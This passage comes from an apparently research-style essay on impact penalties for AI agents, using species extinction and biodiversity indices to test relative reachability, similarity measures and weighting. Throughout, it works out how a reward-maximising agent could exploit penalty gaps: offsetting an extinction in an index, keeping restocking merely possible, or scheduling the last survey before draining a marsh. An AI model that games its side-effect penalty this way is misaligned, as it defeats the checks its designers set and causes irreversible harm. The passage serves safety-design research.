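If restocking is impossible, separate entries protect the first regions well, but the loss that makes the species extinct gets the smallest penalty. If restocking is possible, the agent can undo each of the first four losses, so they carry no penalty. The fifth loss then rules out 31 of the 32 combinations, every one that includes the species. Dividing the map more finely therefore protects local populations only if the model treats moving animals as impossible, or discounts reachability enough for the time restocking takes to matter.

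Restocking from a single remnant can work. *Chromosome-Scale Genome Architecture and Historical Demography of the Southern White Rhinoceros* describes how southern white rhinos recovered from fewer than about 50 to 100 animals in the early twentieth century to more than 20,000 a century later, though they still depend on conservation. But an agent that relied on restocking would have an incentive to let a species disappear everywhere except one well-kept reserve. The roughly 50 surviving Javan rhinos all live in one national park on a coast exposed to tsunamis. An agent that had reduced the species to this state might have received little or no penalty under any of the three lists in the table, as long as it could have moved some of the rhinos elsewhere.

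### What counts as a species

In August 2025 the number of recognized giraffe species rose from one to four, although the giraffes themselves had not changed. For IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*, a group of the organization's specialists reviewed genetic, anatomical and geographic evidence and divided what had been one species with nine subspecies into four. Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* lists them as the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffe.

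Suppose an agent could exterminate any of these groups. Under the old list, killing every reticulated giraffe has no penalty, because other giraffes are still present. Under the new list, the penalty is 1/2. The penalty for killing all giraffes rises from 1/2 to 15/16, and it would be 511/512 if the list counted the nine subspecies separately.

The split can also change the penalty for losing an unrelated species. Suppose a world list has entries for the island's rail and for giraffes, and the agent on the island cannot harm a giraffe. With one giraffe entry there are four combinations, and losing the rail makes one of them unreachable, a penalty of 1/4. With four giraffe entries there are 32 combinations, and the penalty for the same loss is 1/32. Splitting the giraffe entry has therefore made the penalty for draining the rail's marsh eight times smaller. Averaging only over reachable states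 would prevent this, but the penalty for losing giraffes would still change.

Changes to the species list also cause problems for a fixed baseline, because the record of the starting state uses the old entries. Matching old entries to new ones by scientific name would be a mistake, since *Giraffa camelopardalis* used to mean every giraffe and now means only the northern one. If northern giraffes died out, a program that matched the names would record the loss of all giraffes, even though three other species were still alive. More revisions are likely, because IUCN's giraffe specialists intend to keep updating their classification as new evidence appears.

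Whether the northern white rhino's extinction would count depends on how the animal is classified. Most biologists treat it as a subspecies of the white rhino, so the white rhino's entry would stay at "present" after the last two northern ones died, because thousands of southern ones would remain. Groves, Fernando and Robovský (2010), in *The Sixth Rhino*, argued that it is a separate species because its teeth and skull clearly distinguish it from the southern form. The extinction would give an agent a penalty of 1/2 under their classification and none under the usual one.

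The penalty doesn't count the loss of species that nobody has described, because they aren't on the list. If the marsh holds five unknown species of snail that live nowhere else, draining it causes six extinctions, including the rail's. The penalty is 1/2 because only the rail is listed, but it would be 63/64 if all six species were. Without the rail, it would be zero. Most undescribed species are small, but larger animals can be missing from the list too. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) links to a report of a new cat species in Bolivia, the first in over a century.

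Describing the five snail species from old shells after they had died out wouldn't help either. The new entries would be "absent" in both the baseline and the actual world, so they would add no loss, and they could shrink the other penalties as the extra giraffe entries did. An entry for the habitat would be a better safeguard. "Marsh" and "no marsh" are easy to tell apart, and the entry would protect the snails even if nobody knew about them. But if the agent could flood the land again, the marsh would count as recoverable and this entry would add no penalty for draining it, even though the snails would not come back.

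### Whether an extinction can be reversed

Everything so far has treated extinction as an absorbing state, but whether it is one depends on what the agent is able to do. If the agent could bring the rails back with probability p, then without discounting the penalty for a first extinction is

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1-p}{2}$$

In the parcel example, the β needed to protect the marsh is 2/(1 − p). It rises from 2 when revival is impossible (p = 0) to 20 when p is 0.9 and 200 when p is 0.99. If p is 1, no β is high enough. An agent that is better at restoring species therefore has less reason to spare them.

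Reachability measures what the agent *could* do, so an extinction that it could reverse but never does gets the same penalty as one that it reverses. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for the reward lost along the way, and they suggest adding a term for this. Without it, a revival that would use up a country's whole conservation budget counts the same as one that is free.

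The public evidence available to a model could lead to very different values of p. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out some 12,000 years ago. Its scientists read DNA from fossils, edited grey wolf cells to add dire wolf traits, cloned the cells and implanted the embryos in dogs. On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more pups, bringing the total to five. A Reuters report in The Straits Times calls the dire wolf the first species resurrected after extinction.

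The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which covers wolves and other wild dogs, disagreed within days of the first announcement. Its *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concludes that the animals are neither dire wolves nor acceptable stand-ins for them. The dispute is partly about biology and partly about which cell of the description the animals belong in.

| What has to exist again | Do the five animals qualify? |
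|---|---|
| An animal that looks like a dire wolf | Colossal thinks so; the IUCN specialists found no evidence of it |
| An animal with a dire wolf's genome | No |
| A population that can breed | No |
| A predator in the dire wolf's old role | No, because prey such as mammoths and giant ground sloths are extinct too |

*Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"* (Coyne, 2026) compares the company's 20 edits with the roughly 12 million DNA bases that differ between grey wolves and dire wolves, which is one edit for every 600,000 differences. All five animals are genetically male. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) reports that one of them, Khaleesi, developed outwardly female anatomy but has no working ovaries. The five come from only two grey wolves, whereas the company's ideal for a breeding population is 50. The company plans to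 add fertile females but not to release any of the animals into the wild.

Colossal's claim that its animals are dire wolves rests on appearance. According to Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, the company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defines species by how they look, while most scientists define them by whether animals can interbreed and have fertile young. Its chief executive, Ben Lamm, insists that the claim is right and calls the disagreement "a question about words and taxonomy, not about biology". The definition matters for an impact penalty, however. If the entry "rail present" required only a bird that looked right, an agent could drain the marsh, edit a few genes in a common mainland rail and count the island species as recovered. The ability to do this would reduce the penalty for draining the marsh to zero, even before the agent had edited any genes.

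Frozen tissue raises the same problem in a more plausible form, since the cells come from the species itself. In June 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced an agreement between the US Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal Biosciences to store tissue and cell lines from threatened species. Colossal hopes eventually to cover all of the more than 2,300 species on the US endangered list, and mentions possibly restoring any that are lost. An agent with an impact penalty could use such a bank to prepare for an extinction. Freezing cells from a few rails is better than not freezing them, but it is a poor reason to drain the marsh. Yet if the agent's model gave those cells a 90% chance of producing rails again, freezing them would reduce the penalty for draining the marsh from 0.5 to 0.05.

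People can reason this way too. Mountain Journal's *As Interior Secretary Doug Burgum Touts Revival of Dire Wolf* quotes Burgum telling his staff in April 2025 that anyone in anguish about losing a species could now bring it back: "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". The Canid Specialist Group had warned that talk of reversing extinction could make saving living species seem less urgent. Zimmer and Einhorn (2026) noted that when the government announced the tissue bank, it was also weakening protections for endangered species. Colossal presents the bank as an addition to habitat protection, not a replacement. IUCN's specialists do think gene editing might one day help small, inbred populations. In September 2026, IUCN's Species Survival Commission and Colossal's charitable foundation began a $4 million conservation partnership (Colossal Biosciences, *IUCN Species Survival Commission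 and Colossal Foundation Launch $4 Million Partnership*, 2026).

Judging by the northern white rhino, an estimate of 90% would probably be far too optimistic for most frozen cells. BioRescue has a living egg donor, frozen sperm, dozens of embryos and a closely related animal to carry them, but it still has no calf. A species known only from frozen cells would be much harder to restore. Discounting would help limit the effect of an optimistic estimate. With monthly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a revival certain to succeed in 20 years has a reachability of only 0.09. But the same discounting would also make many natural recoveries, including those of slow breeders, count as hardly better than extinction.

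Designers could avoid estimating p by ruling that no extinct species can return. This would agree with Philip Seddon, a zoologist who chaired IUCN's working group on de-extinction and told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever". An agent would then get the full penalty for killing the last rail, regardless of any frozen genetic material. But once the last two northern white rhinos had died, an agent could throw away all 39 frozen embryos without a penalty, because the species would already count as impossible to recover.

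## Describing the world by biodiversity indices

A biodiversity index reduces information about many species to a single number and loses the species' names, which a species list keeps. A description based on the index treats all worlds with the same number as the same state. *Diversity from genes to ecosystems* states that diversity indices in general "create equivalence classes", groups of communities that count as equal because their index values match. In an impact penalty, each of these groups is a cell, so the penalty can miss any change that does not alter the index value.

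### Species richness

*Species richness* is the number of species present. The island has three. Draining the marsh reduces this to two, and settling foreign ducks brings it back to three. Without discounting, the plain unreachability penalty for draining the marsh is zero even if the agent never settles the ducks, because it could still do so and reach a richness of three.

Relative reachability is stricter because it takes every value into account, not just the old one. Suppose the agent could exterminate any of n species and nobody can introduce others. It can then reach every richness from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 cells. Each extinction lowers the highest reachable value by one, so the penalty is always 1/(n + 1). This improves on the species list, where each extinction has half the penalty of the one before. In the example of ten marshes, each with its own species of rail, any β above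 11 deters the agent from draining a marsh for a reward of 1, however many rail species have already died out.

The improvement depends on the agent having no replacement species to bring in. If it could bring in any of 100 mainland species, the island's richness could be anything from 0 to 103. Losing the rails removes one of these 104 values, so the penalty is about 0.01. If the island has room for only 20 species, the agent can reach every value from 0 to 20 with or without the rails, so the penalty is zero.

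### Shannon diversity and Hill numbers

Richness gives a species with one survivor the same weight as a species with a million. Many other indices also use each species' share of the animals, p. *Shannon entropy*, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain someone would be about the species of an animal picked at random. Its exponential is an *effective number of species*, meaning the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. It belongs to a family called *Hill numbers*:

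$$^{q}D=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order q determines how much common species dominate the index. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains that order 0 is species richness, order 1 (taken as a limit) is the exponential of Shannon entropy, and order 2 is Simpson diversity, which gives rare species very little weight.

Suppose five species make up 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1% of the animals. The rarest species dies out, and the numbers of the other four later become more even.

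| Shares of the animals | Richness | Shannon | Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1% | 5 | 3.21 | 2.75 |
| Rarest species gone | 4 | 3.07 | 2.69 |
| Survivors at 44, 34, 17 and 5% | 4 | 3.25 | 2.94 |

The extinction lowers richness by 20%, Shannon diversity by 4% and Simpson diversity by 2%. Once the abundances of the surviving species have evened out, Shannon and Simpson diversity are both higher than they were with all five species. Shannon diversity rises from 3.07 to 3.25, passing its original value of 3.21, so that value is still reachable after the extinction. A penalty for making it unreachable is therefore zero, even though a species has been permanently lost.

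Relative reachability again depends on the highest value the agent could reach. If the agent could make all the species equally common, losing one would lower that value from 5 to 4, a quarter of the range from 1 to 5. But if the rarest species depends on a small patch of habitat and can never make up more than 1% of the animals, the highest value is 4.17 with the species and 4 without it, so its extinction removes only about 5% of the range. A species confined to one marsh, like the rail, would get very little protection, and none if a foreign species could take over its share.

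By design, Hill numbers do not depend on which species is which. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* lists symmetry among the requirements they meet, meaning that swapping the species' names must not change the value. Hill numbers also do not depend on the total number of animals, so an agent could kill half the rails, half the gulls and half the beetles without changing any index in the table.

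### Turnover in real communities

Ecologists have found many places where the number of species stays about the same while the species themselves change. In *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss*, Dornelas and colleagues (2014) analysed 100 series of repeated surveys covering 35,613 species of animals and plants. The number of species tended to rise in 59 series and fall in 41, and the trend was close to zero in most series, although the researchers had expected most communities to lose species.

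To measure changes in composition, they compared each survey with the first one in its series and calculated what share of the species found in either survey occurred in both. This share fell in 79 of the 100 series, at an average rate equivalent to replacing about 10% of the species per decade. Simulations of random local extinction and colonisation produced almost no such trend. The results show that a large change in which species live somewhere may not show up in richness. The 79 declines should not be counted as extinctions, because a species that disappears from a survey site may survive elsewhere.

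Indices that use abundance can miss such changes too. *Cross-continental analysis of coastal biodiversity change* found no consistent trend in the effective number of species across 66 series, although an average of 29% of the species and other groups recorded were exchanged each year. Magurran and Henderson (2010), in *Temporal turnover and the maintenance of diversity in ecological assemblages*, used three decades of data on fish in an estuary to model different patterns of turnover. The classical diversity measures were much the same under all but the most extreme patterns. Measures that tracked each species matched those of the real community under far fewer patterns.

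More recent evidence suggests that species richness does reflect some human damage. *The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) combined 2,133 publications covering 97,783 sites. It compared sites affected by people with similar unaffected sites, rather than following sites through time. Species composition shifted under all five human pressures it examined, including pollution and climate change. Local richness was also lower, with about 17% fewer species at affected sites (an average log ratio of −0.181).

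Part of the disagreement may come from bias in the time series. *Biodiversity time series are biased towards increasing species richness in changing environments* (Kuczynski, Ontiveros and Hillebrand, 2023) shows that richness can appear to rise even when colonisation and extinction are equally frequent, because surveys detect colonisations earlier. A new species is counted as soon as its first member arrives, but a declining species is still counted until its last member has gone. An agent that introduced one species and doomed another would benefit from the same delay in recording the loss.

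### The Living Planet Index

The *Living Planet Index* is based on population sizes, so it can register a decline long before a species disappears. The conservation organisation WWF and the Zoological Society of London produce it for mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, worked out the exact procedure from its computer code. The program estimates each population's size for any missing years, divides each year's size by the previous year's and takes the logarithm. It averages these logarithms within each species, then across the species in a group such as birds, and then across groups, regions and ecosystems. If λ is the final average for a year, the index is

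$$I_t=I_{t-1}\times 10^{\lambda}$$

starting from 1 in 1970. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean of the ratios, so one doubling cancels one halving. If the rails fall from 40 to 20 while the gulls increase from 1,000 to 2,000, the index stays at 1. Toszogyova and colleagues defend this property because populations grow and shrink by multiplication. That is a good reason to use it for an average trend, but 1,000 extra gulls don't make the remaining rails any safer.

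The formula doesn't work for extinction because zero has no logarithm. If a population's series contains a zero, the program therefore adds 1% of the population's average size to every year's value. The choice of 1% is arbitrary, but it determines how much an extinction lowers the index. For a steady population of 40 rails, the program adds 0.4, so extinction becomes a fall from 40.4 to 0.4, or 101-fold. In an index of 100 equally weighted species, the other 99 could offset this fall by growing 4.8% each. If the program added 0.1% instead, the fall would be 1,001-fold and the others would have to grow 7.2% each.

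Toszogyova and colleagues recommend removing the zeros, which raised the index's final value from 32.7% to 51.9% of its 1970 level. They argue that dying out is a different process from fluctuating and needs a separate analysis. An impact penalty that removed the zeros without adding that analysis would be worse than one that kept them, because a series that went from 40 rails to none would end at 40 and the extinction would have no effect on the index.

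A few populations can also have a large effect on the average. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, removed the 354 most strongly declining of 14,700 populations (2.4%), and the average changed from a decline of more than 50% since 1970 to slight growth. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations instead deepened the decline to 71%. In the latest edition, the average decline was 73%, but only 50% of the 35,803 populations were declining, while 43% were increasing and 7% were stable (Ritchie, 2026, *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*).

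Leung and colleagues see this sensitivity as a reason to look for more informative indices. It is partly an advantage for an impact penalty, because designers want the penalty to respond to the collapse of a few populations. But the index is just as sensitive to rapid growth, so a boom in a few populations can hide a collapse in others.

How much a population counts also depends on how the program groups and weights the data. Toszogyova and colleagues found that one declining viper population was the only one representing reptiles and amphibians in Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. Removing the four records from those years raised the final value of the region's land index from 0.83 to 1.72. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* reports that weighting groups and regions by their number of species changed the global index's decline between 1970 and 2012 from 20% to 58%.

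### The Red List Index

The *Red List Index* measures the average extinction risk of a set of species. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, give its current formula, which with the usual weights is

$$RLI=1-\frac{\sum_s W_s}{5N}$$

N is the number of assessed species, excluding those with too little data. The weight W is 0 for a species of Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. The index is 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if every species is Extinct.

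Every step between categories counts the same. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* points out that a species moving from Least Concern to Near Threatened has the same effect as one moving from Critically Endangered to Extinct. An agent could therefore wipe out the rails, which are already Critically Endangered, and restore the index by improving the status of a Vulnerable bat by one category.

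Butchart and colleagues also describe weights based on estimated extinction risk: 0.0005 for Near Threatened, 0.005 for Vulnerable, 0.05 for Endangered, 0.5 for Critically Endangered and 1 for Extinct. With these weights, it would take 112 Vulnerable bat species improving by one category, or two Critically Endangered species moving to Endangered, to make up for the rails. Compilers mostly use equal steps, because the risk-based weights make the index depend largely on movements into and out of the Critically Endangered category.

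Since any species with fewer than 50 mature individuals is Critically Endangered, killing 39 of the 40 rails wouldn't change the index. Butchart and colleagues acknowledge that the index is fairly insensitive because its categories are so broad. But it handles changes in classification well. Its compilers use the same set of species for every year and revise earlier categories to match current knowledge. A fixed baseline would need the same correction after one giraffe species was reclassified as four.

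### Intactness measures

An intactness measure compares the abundance of each native species with a reference, such as its abundance in a large protected area. *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* (Clements, Biggs and colleagues, 2025) maps the *Biodiversity Intactness Index* using estimates from 200 experts for around 50,000 species of vertebrates and plants. The index is the average share of the original populations that remains, with all native species weighted equally. Foreign species don't count, so the arrival of ducks would not make up for the loss of the rails.

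The region scored 76%. Large plant-eating mammals had kept only 20–52% of their original numbers, but there are few such species, so they affect the average much less than plants, bats and rodents. A gain in one native species can also offset a loss in another, because the experts could give a species a score of up to 2 if it thrived under human land use. If the island's rails die out and its gulls double, the scores are 0, 2 and 1, and the average is still 1.

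*Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index* instead calculates intactness by multiplying the total abundance of organisms by the community's similarity to an intact one. This method also allows compensation. If losing the rails reduced the similarity to two thirds, 50% more animals could bring the product back to 1, provided the increase didn't reduce the similarity further.

Under *mean species abundance*, it is harder to offset the loss of one species with gains in another. *A Global Assessment of Plant and Animal Community Responses to Forest Management* describes how the measure divides each species' abundance by its abundance at a reference site and leaves out species absent from that site. The measure also caps each ratio at 1, so extra gulls add nothing once they reach their reference level. With the rails gone, the island's average can't rise above two thirds.

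### Why an agent makes the gaps more serious

The next table shows how draining the marsh affects each index. The reference is the island's present populations, and the gulls and beetles are assumed to be of Least Concern.

| Index | Before | After draining | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species richness | 3 | 2 | Settling ducks |
| Shannon diversity | 1.39 | 1.36 | Killing about 1,100 beetles |
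| Living Planet Index | 1 | 0.21 | Ten times as many gulls and beetles |
| Red List Index | 0.73 | 0.67 | Improving another threatened species by one category, if the index covers one |
| Mean species abundance | 1 | 0.67 | Nothing |

Killing beetles raises Shannon diversity because beetles make up most of the island's animals, so having fewer of them makes the species' shares of the total population more even. An ecologist who saw the rails disappear and the beetles decline would call it a bad year, although the index would be unchanged.

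When ecologists monitor a community, usually nobody is trying to keep the index steady, so changes offset each other in the index only by coincidence. The index can be a reasonable guide to damage if the usual causes of harm, such as pollution and land clearing, tend to lower it. An agent with an impact penalty instead compares its plans and picks the one with the highest reward after the penalty. Suppose one plan in a thousand wipes out a species without changing the index. A monitoring programme might never encounter such a case, but the agent would choose that plan whenever it scored highest.

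The agent would also look for the easiest way to offset its effect on the index. The Living Planet Index depends on ratios, so increasing a population of two frogs to 202 counts as much as increasing 1,000 gulls to 101,000. If the frogs had the same weight as the rails, releasing 200 captive-bred frogs would cancel the rails' extinction. An agent could do even better by finding a population with as much influence on the index as the vipers had. If the index were calculated from surveys, the agent could also arrange for the last survey of the rails to take place before the marsh was drained.

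How much of this the agent has to carry out depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the difference between the index and its baseline value, the agent has to release the frogs, which is the offsetting that an inaction baseline encourages. If the agent is penalised for making the old index value unreachable, it only needs to be able to release them. These conclusions follow from the formulas, but the ecological studies can't show how often an agent would find such plans, because nobody was steering the communities they observed towards an index value.

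### What indices are good for

The main argument for indices is that people can estimate them. A description by population sizes needs a count of every species, and nobody has one for most invertebrates. *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (Ledger, Loh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Living Planet Index summarises the trends of many species, responds to changes from year to year and works at any scale from a district to the whole world. The Red List Index needs less precise data, so it can cover nearly all the species in a group, including ones that are hard to survey. An index is also far easier to compute with. A list that records each of 50,000 species as present or absent has 2^50,000 possible states, while an index rounded to the nearest hundredth may have only about a hundred.

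A reader of a report on the state of nature can allow for one index's gaps by looking at others. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) says that its global average "hides local details" and sets it beside the Red List Index, the Biodiversity Intactness Index and records of extinctions, all of which point to decline. An agent that maximises its reward has no reason to allow for these gaps unless its designers include the other measures in its penalty.

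Of the indices considered here, mean species abundance hides the fewest losses. It compares each species with its own reference level, ignores newly arrived species and doesn't count any abundance above the reference level. But a gain in one species that is below its reference level can still offset a loss in another. Suppose the reference levels are 100 rails and 2,000 gulls, so the island's 40 rails score 0.4 and its 1,000 gulls score 0.5, while its beetles score 1. The average is 0.63. If the agent drains the marsh, which wipes out the rails, and then helps the gulls recover fully, the average rises to 0.67.

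Relative reachability would penalize this extinction, provided the agent could otherwise have brought every species up to its reference level. The highest average within reach falls from 1 to two thirds, and helping the gulls doesn't change that. Each further extinction of a native species lowers the highest average by the same amount, but with 50,000 species that amount is only 1/50,000. Permanently reducing every species by 1%, for example by building roads, would get the same penalty as exterminating 500 of them. An agent would therefore get a lower penalty for exterminating 499 species than for the 1% reduction.

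## Similarity measures, weights and combined levels

Every description so far sorts worlds into cells, so a world with 39 rails either counts as the same as one with 40 or it doesn't. A penalty based on reachability can be less strict by giving partial credit for coming close to a target, weighting some targets more than others, or combining separate scores for species, population sizes and individual animals.

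### Partial credit for coming close

In a world with very many states, an agent can rarely reach any particular one exactly. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) encountered this problem in *SafeLife 1.0*, where patterns on a grid grow and die by fixed rules. Once randomness is added, nearly every state the agent visits is unique, which makes reachability hard to use.

Krakovna and colleagues propose a remedy in an appendix, *similarity-based reachability*. The designers choose a distance δ between states, and the agent gets a credit of e^(−δ) for being at distance δ from the target:

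$$R_\delta(x;s)=\max_\pi\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma_r)\gamma_r^{\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\,s)}\right]$$

Here x_t^π is the state after t steps of policy π. The credit is 1 at the target and approaches 0 far from it. The formula takes a weighted average of the credit over time. The undiscounted version uses the credit the agent could sustain in the long run.

A simple distance for the island is the sum of the proportional shortfalls in each species. If the target has 40 rails and the rails are extinct, the distance is 1, the credit is 0.37 and the loss is 0.63. If only one beetle out of 10,000 is missing, the loss is 0.0001. In the long-run version, neither walking across the island nor culling half the gulls causes any loss, because the numbers recover. Draining the marsh causes a loss of 0.63 for every target that includes rails. Settling ducks doesn't reduce this loss,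 because ducks don't make up a shortfall of rails.

This version also handles doomed species better than ordinary reachability does. If the agent kills 39 of the 40 rails, the survivor will die without young, so the long-run loss is already 0.63. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their formula reduces to ordinary reachability if the distance is zero between identical states and infinite between all others. But their proof assumes that the agent stays in the target state after reaching it, and a state with a doomed population can't last.

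The result depends heavily on which distance measure is used. Many ecologists compare populations by their ratio, which suggests a logarithmic distance, ln((target + 1)/(actual + 1)). Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero. The table gives the credit lost on each day that a population is below its target, under three distance measures.

| Population compared with target | Proportional shortfall | Logarithmic | Half the logarithmic |
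|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 of 10,000 beetles | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 500 of 1,000 gulls | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 20 of 40 rails | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 1 of 40 rails | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0 of 40 rails | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

With the proportional shortfall, losing the first of the 40 rails lowers the credit by 0.025 and losing the last lowers it by only 0.009, although for a rare species the last loss should count for more. A logarithmic distance gives more weight to the last few animals, but the exponential in the credit cancels the logarithm, so each loss lowers the credit by the same amount, 1/41. If the logarithmic distance is halved, losing the last rail lowers the credit about five times as much as losing the first.

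### Why no distance is neutral

Every state abstraction is a special case of a distance, with zero between states in the same cell and infinity between states in different cells. But with a distance, designers have to choose a number for every pair of states, rather than just decide whether to group them.

Naiff and Goel describe the *orbit imbalance problem* to show that physics can't settle the choice. Suppose an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. If change is measured as mass times distance moved, killing every human is trivial by comparison. Moving the Earth by one metre amounts to about 6 × 10²⁴ kilogram-metres, roughly a million times more than moving eight billion people by the width of the planet (about 5 × 10¹⁸). An agent that minimised this measure might kill people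 if that helped it to correct the orbit.

Naiff and Goel add that it doesn't help to measure only large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, because people care far less about the distance between galaxies than about human lives. The proportional shortfall isn't neutral either, because it treats halving the gulls as exactly as bad as halving the rails and ignores which individual animals are alive. A distance that tracked individuals would again penalise every footstep.

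Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water in the bucket was special. In her view, preferences can enter a measure through the description of the world, through weights on the options, or both. She thought a separate penalty might still be worthwhile because people could inspect it more easily than a single reward that included everything.

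Krakovna and colleagues tested only exact reachability, and nobody seems to have published a test of the similarity version since. Researchers have implemented distances without reachability. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one arrangement of living cells into another. Moving a cell one square counts as 0.20, moving it five squares as 0.76, and removing it as 1. They compare average densities over 1,000 time steps, with and without the agent's actions, so a chaotic pattern that regrows adds little to the score. They call the measure "somewhat ad hoc" and use it only to grade agents after training. They argue that an agent trained on it would learn to pass their test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

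Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, train agents with a distance penalty. At each step the agent is penalized for any increase in its distance from the baseline and rewarded for any decrease. Increases and decreases cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the agent's final distance from the baseline. In their grid worlds, the penalty prevented side effects and still let the agents finish their tasks. On the island, however, a gull cull would count in full if the task ended the next day and not at all if it ended after the gulls had recovered. Reachability avoids this difference because it takes future recovery into account.

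### Weights on states

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving each state its own weight, because people value being able to reach some states much more than others:

$$d=\sum_{s} w_s\,\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Weights can correct the bias towards species that people have recorded in detail. Each species' "absent" entry gets a weight of a, its population levels above zero share the remaining 1 − a, and the weight of each combination is the product of its species' weights. The penalty for the first extinction is then 1 − a, however many levels the description has. With a at 1/2, the penalty for losing either the pandas or the beetles is 0.5, whether the description has one level above zero or 100. The penalty for draining the island's marsh is also 0.5, however precisely people count rails. Setting a to zero for a species the agent can't harm prevents that species from diluting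 the other penalties the way the extra giraffe entries did.

The weights can also reflect differences in importance larger than the factor of two that unweighted penalties allow. If a is 0.1 for rails and 0.91 for beetles, the penalties are 0.9 and 0.09, a ratio of ten to one. But the penalties still shrink after each extinction. Once the rails are gone, the penalty for exterminating the beetles is only 0.009, so losing the most valued species makes the penalty for every later loss small. Setting a close to 1 for every species makes the penalties more even. At 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 for the first extinction and 0.039 for the tenth, and a larger β can make up for the smaller penalties.

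Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback in future work. An island with room for 100 rails, 1,000 gulls and 10,000 beetles has about a billion possible combinations of population sizes, too many for people to rate. A program would have to generalise from a few ratings, or people would have to rate species instead of states.

Recent work on learning from feedback suggests that designers might start by ranking harms. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people can give reasons why an agent's behaviour is unsafe, and each reason has a weight. In a car-racing game, for example, designers could make hitting another car at least as serious as hitting a pothole, and hitting a pothole at least as serious as driving on grass. They could likewise rank extinction above lasting decline, and lasting decline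 above a single death. But to use a weighted sum, they would also need to know how many deaths are as bad as a given decline, which the ranking doesn't determine.

Another way to choose weights follows from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which rewards an agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. A state's weight could be the chance that somebody will later want the world in that state. The rails would then get little protection if nobody was likely to ask an agent for anything involving them.

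### One penalty per species

The costs stop shrinking if designers give each species its own target and add up the losses, as with one target per animal:

$$d=\sum_i w_i\,\max\big(R_i(s'_t)-R_i(s_t),\,0\big)$$

R_i is the reachability of any state in which species i is present. If every weight is 1, the penalty is 1 for draining the marsh and 0 for walking across it or culling half the gulls. The tenth extinction adds the same penalty as the first. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each marsh it drains will therefore leave the marshes alone if β is slightly above 1, however many rail species have already died out. Splitting giraffes into four species raises the penalty for losing all of them from 1 to 4 but doesn't change the penalty for losing the rails. A louse that lives only on the rails now adds its own penalty when they go extinct.

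*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) describes the closest thing to this that researchers have built. Its agents learn skills, such as picking up one kind of object, with a penalty for changing any part of the state that the skill isn't meant to affect. The method offers a practical answer to the panda and beetle problem. It divides each variable's weight by the variable's range, so a variable with 100 levels can't outweigh one with two merely because it has more levels.

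One grid used by Colaço Carr and colleagues has two kinds of resources to collect and three plants that die permanently if the agent steps on them. Agents were rewarded for collecting the resources and reaching a corner, and the reward did not depend on the plants. Agents with the penalised skills still learned to spare the plants, while agents with other skills tended to trample them for the reward. The penalty is the square root of a sum of squares, so killing a second plant adds only 41% as much as killing the first, and killing a third adds 32%. It also measures how much has changed, not whether the agent could reverse the change.

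Another grid has variables that the agent can't change separately. It can't collect the treasure without getting muddy, and it spreads more mud on its way to a puddle to wash. Only agents with the penalised skills collected the treasure while leaving fewer than five muddy squares. They failed to do this without the penalty, and did slightly worse when it was very strong. The penalty can therefore work when some side effects are unavoidable, at least in a small grid.

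A sum over species misses cases where each species can still be saved, but not all of them together. Suppose the agent builds a harbour that uses most of the island's fresh water, leaving enough for the rails' marsh or the gulls' pond, but not both. The agent could still save either species, so each target is reachable and the sum is zero. Ordinary relative reachability would give a penalty of 1/4, because the state with both species is no longer reachable. Such conflicts can arise in practice, as with the otters and abalone. Designers could add a target for every pair of species, but 50,000 species make about 1.25 billion pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more species.

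A sum can also count related harms twice. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) avoids this by grouping related penalties and applying only the largest in each group. The penalty is 2 points for inventing facts and 3 for proposing a dangerous treatment, so a model that does both loses 3 points instead of 5. If the rails and their louse were in one group, the penalty for draining the marsh would be the same as for losing the rails alone. That would be right if the louse's extinction is just part of losing the rails, but not if it is a separate loss.

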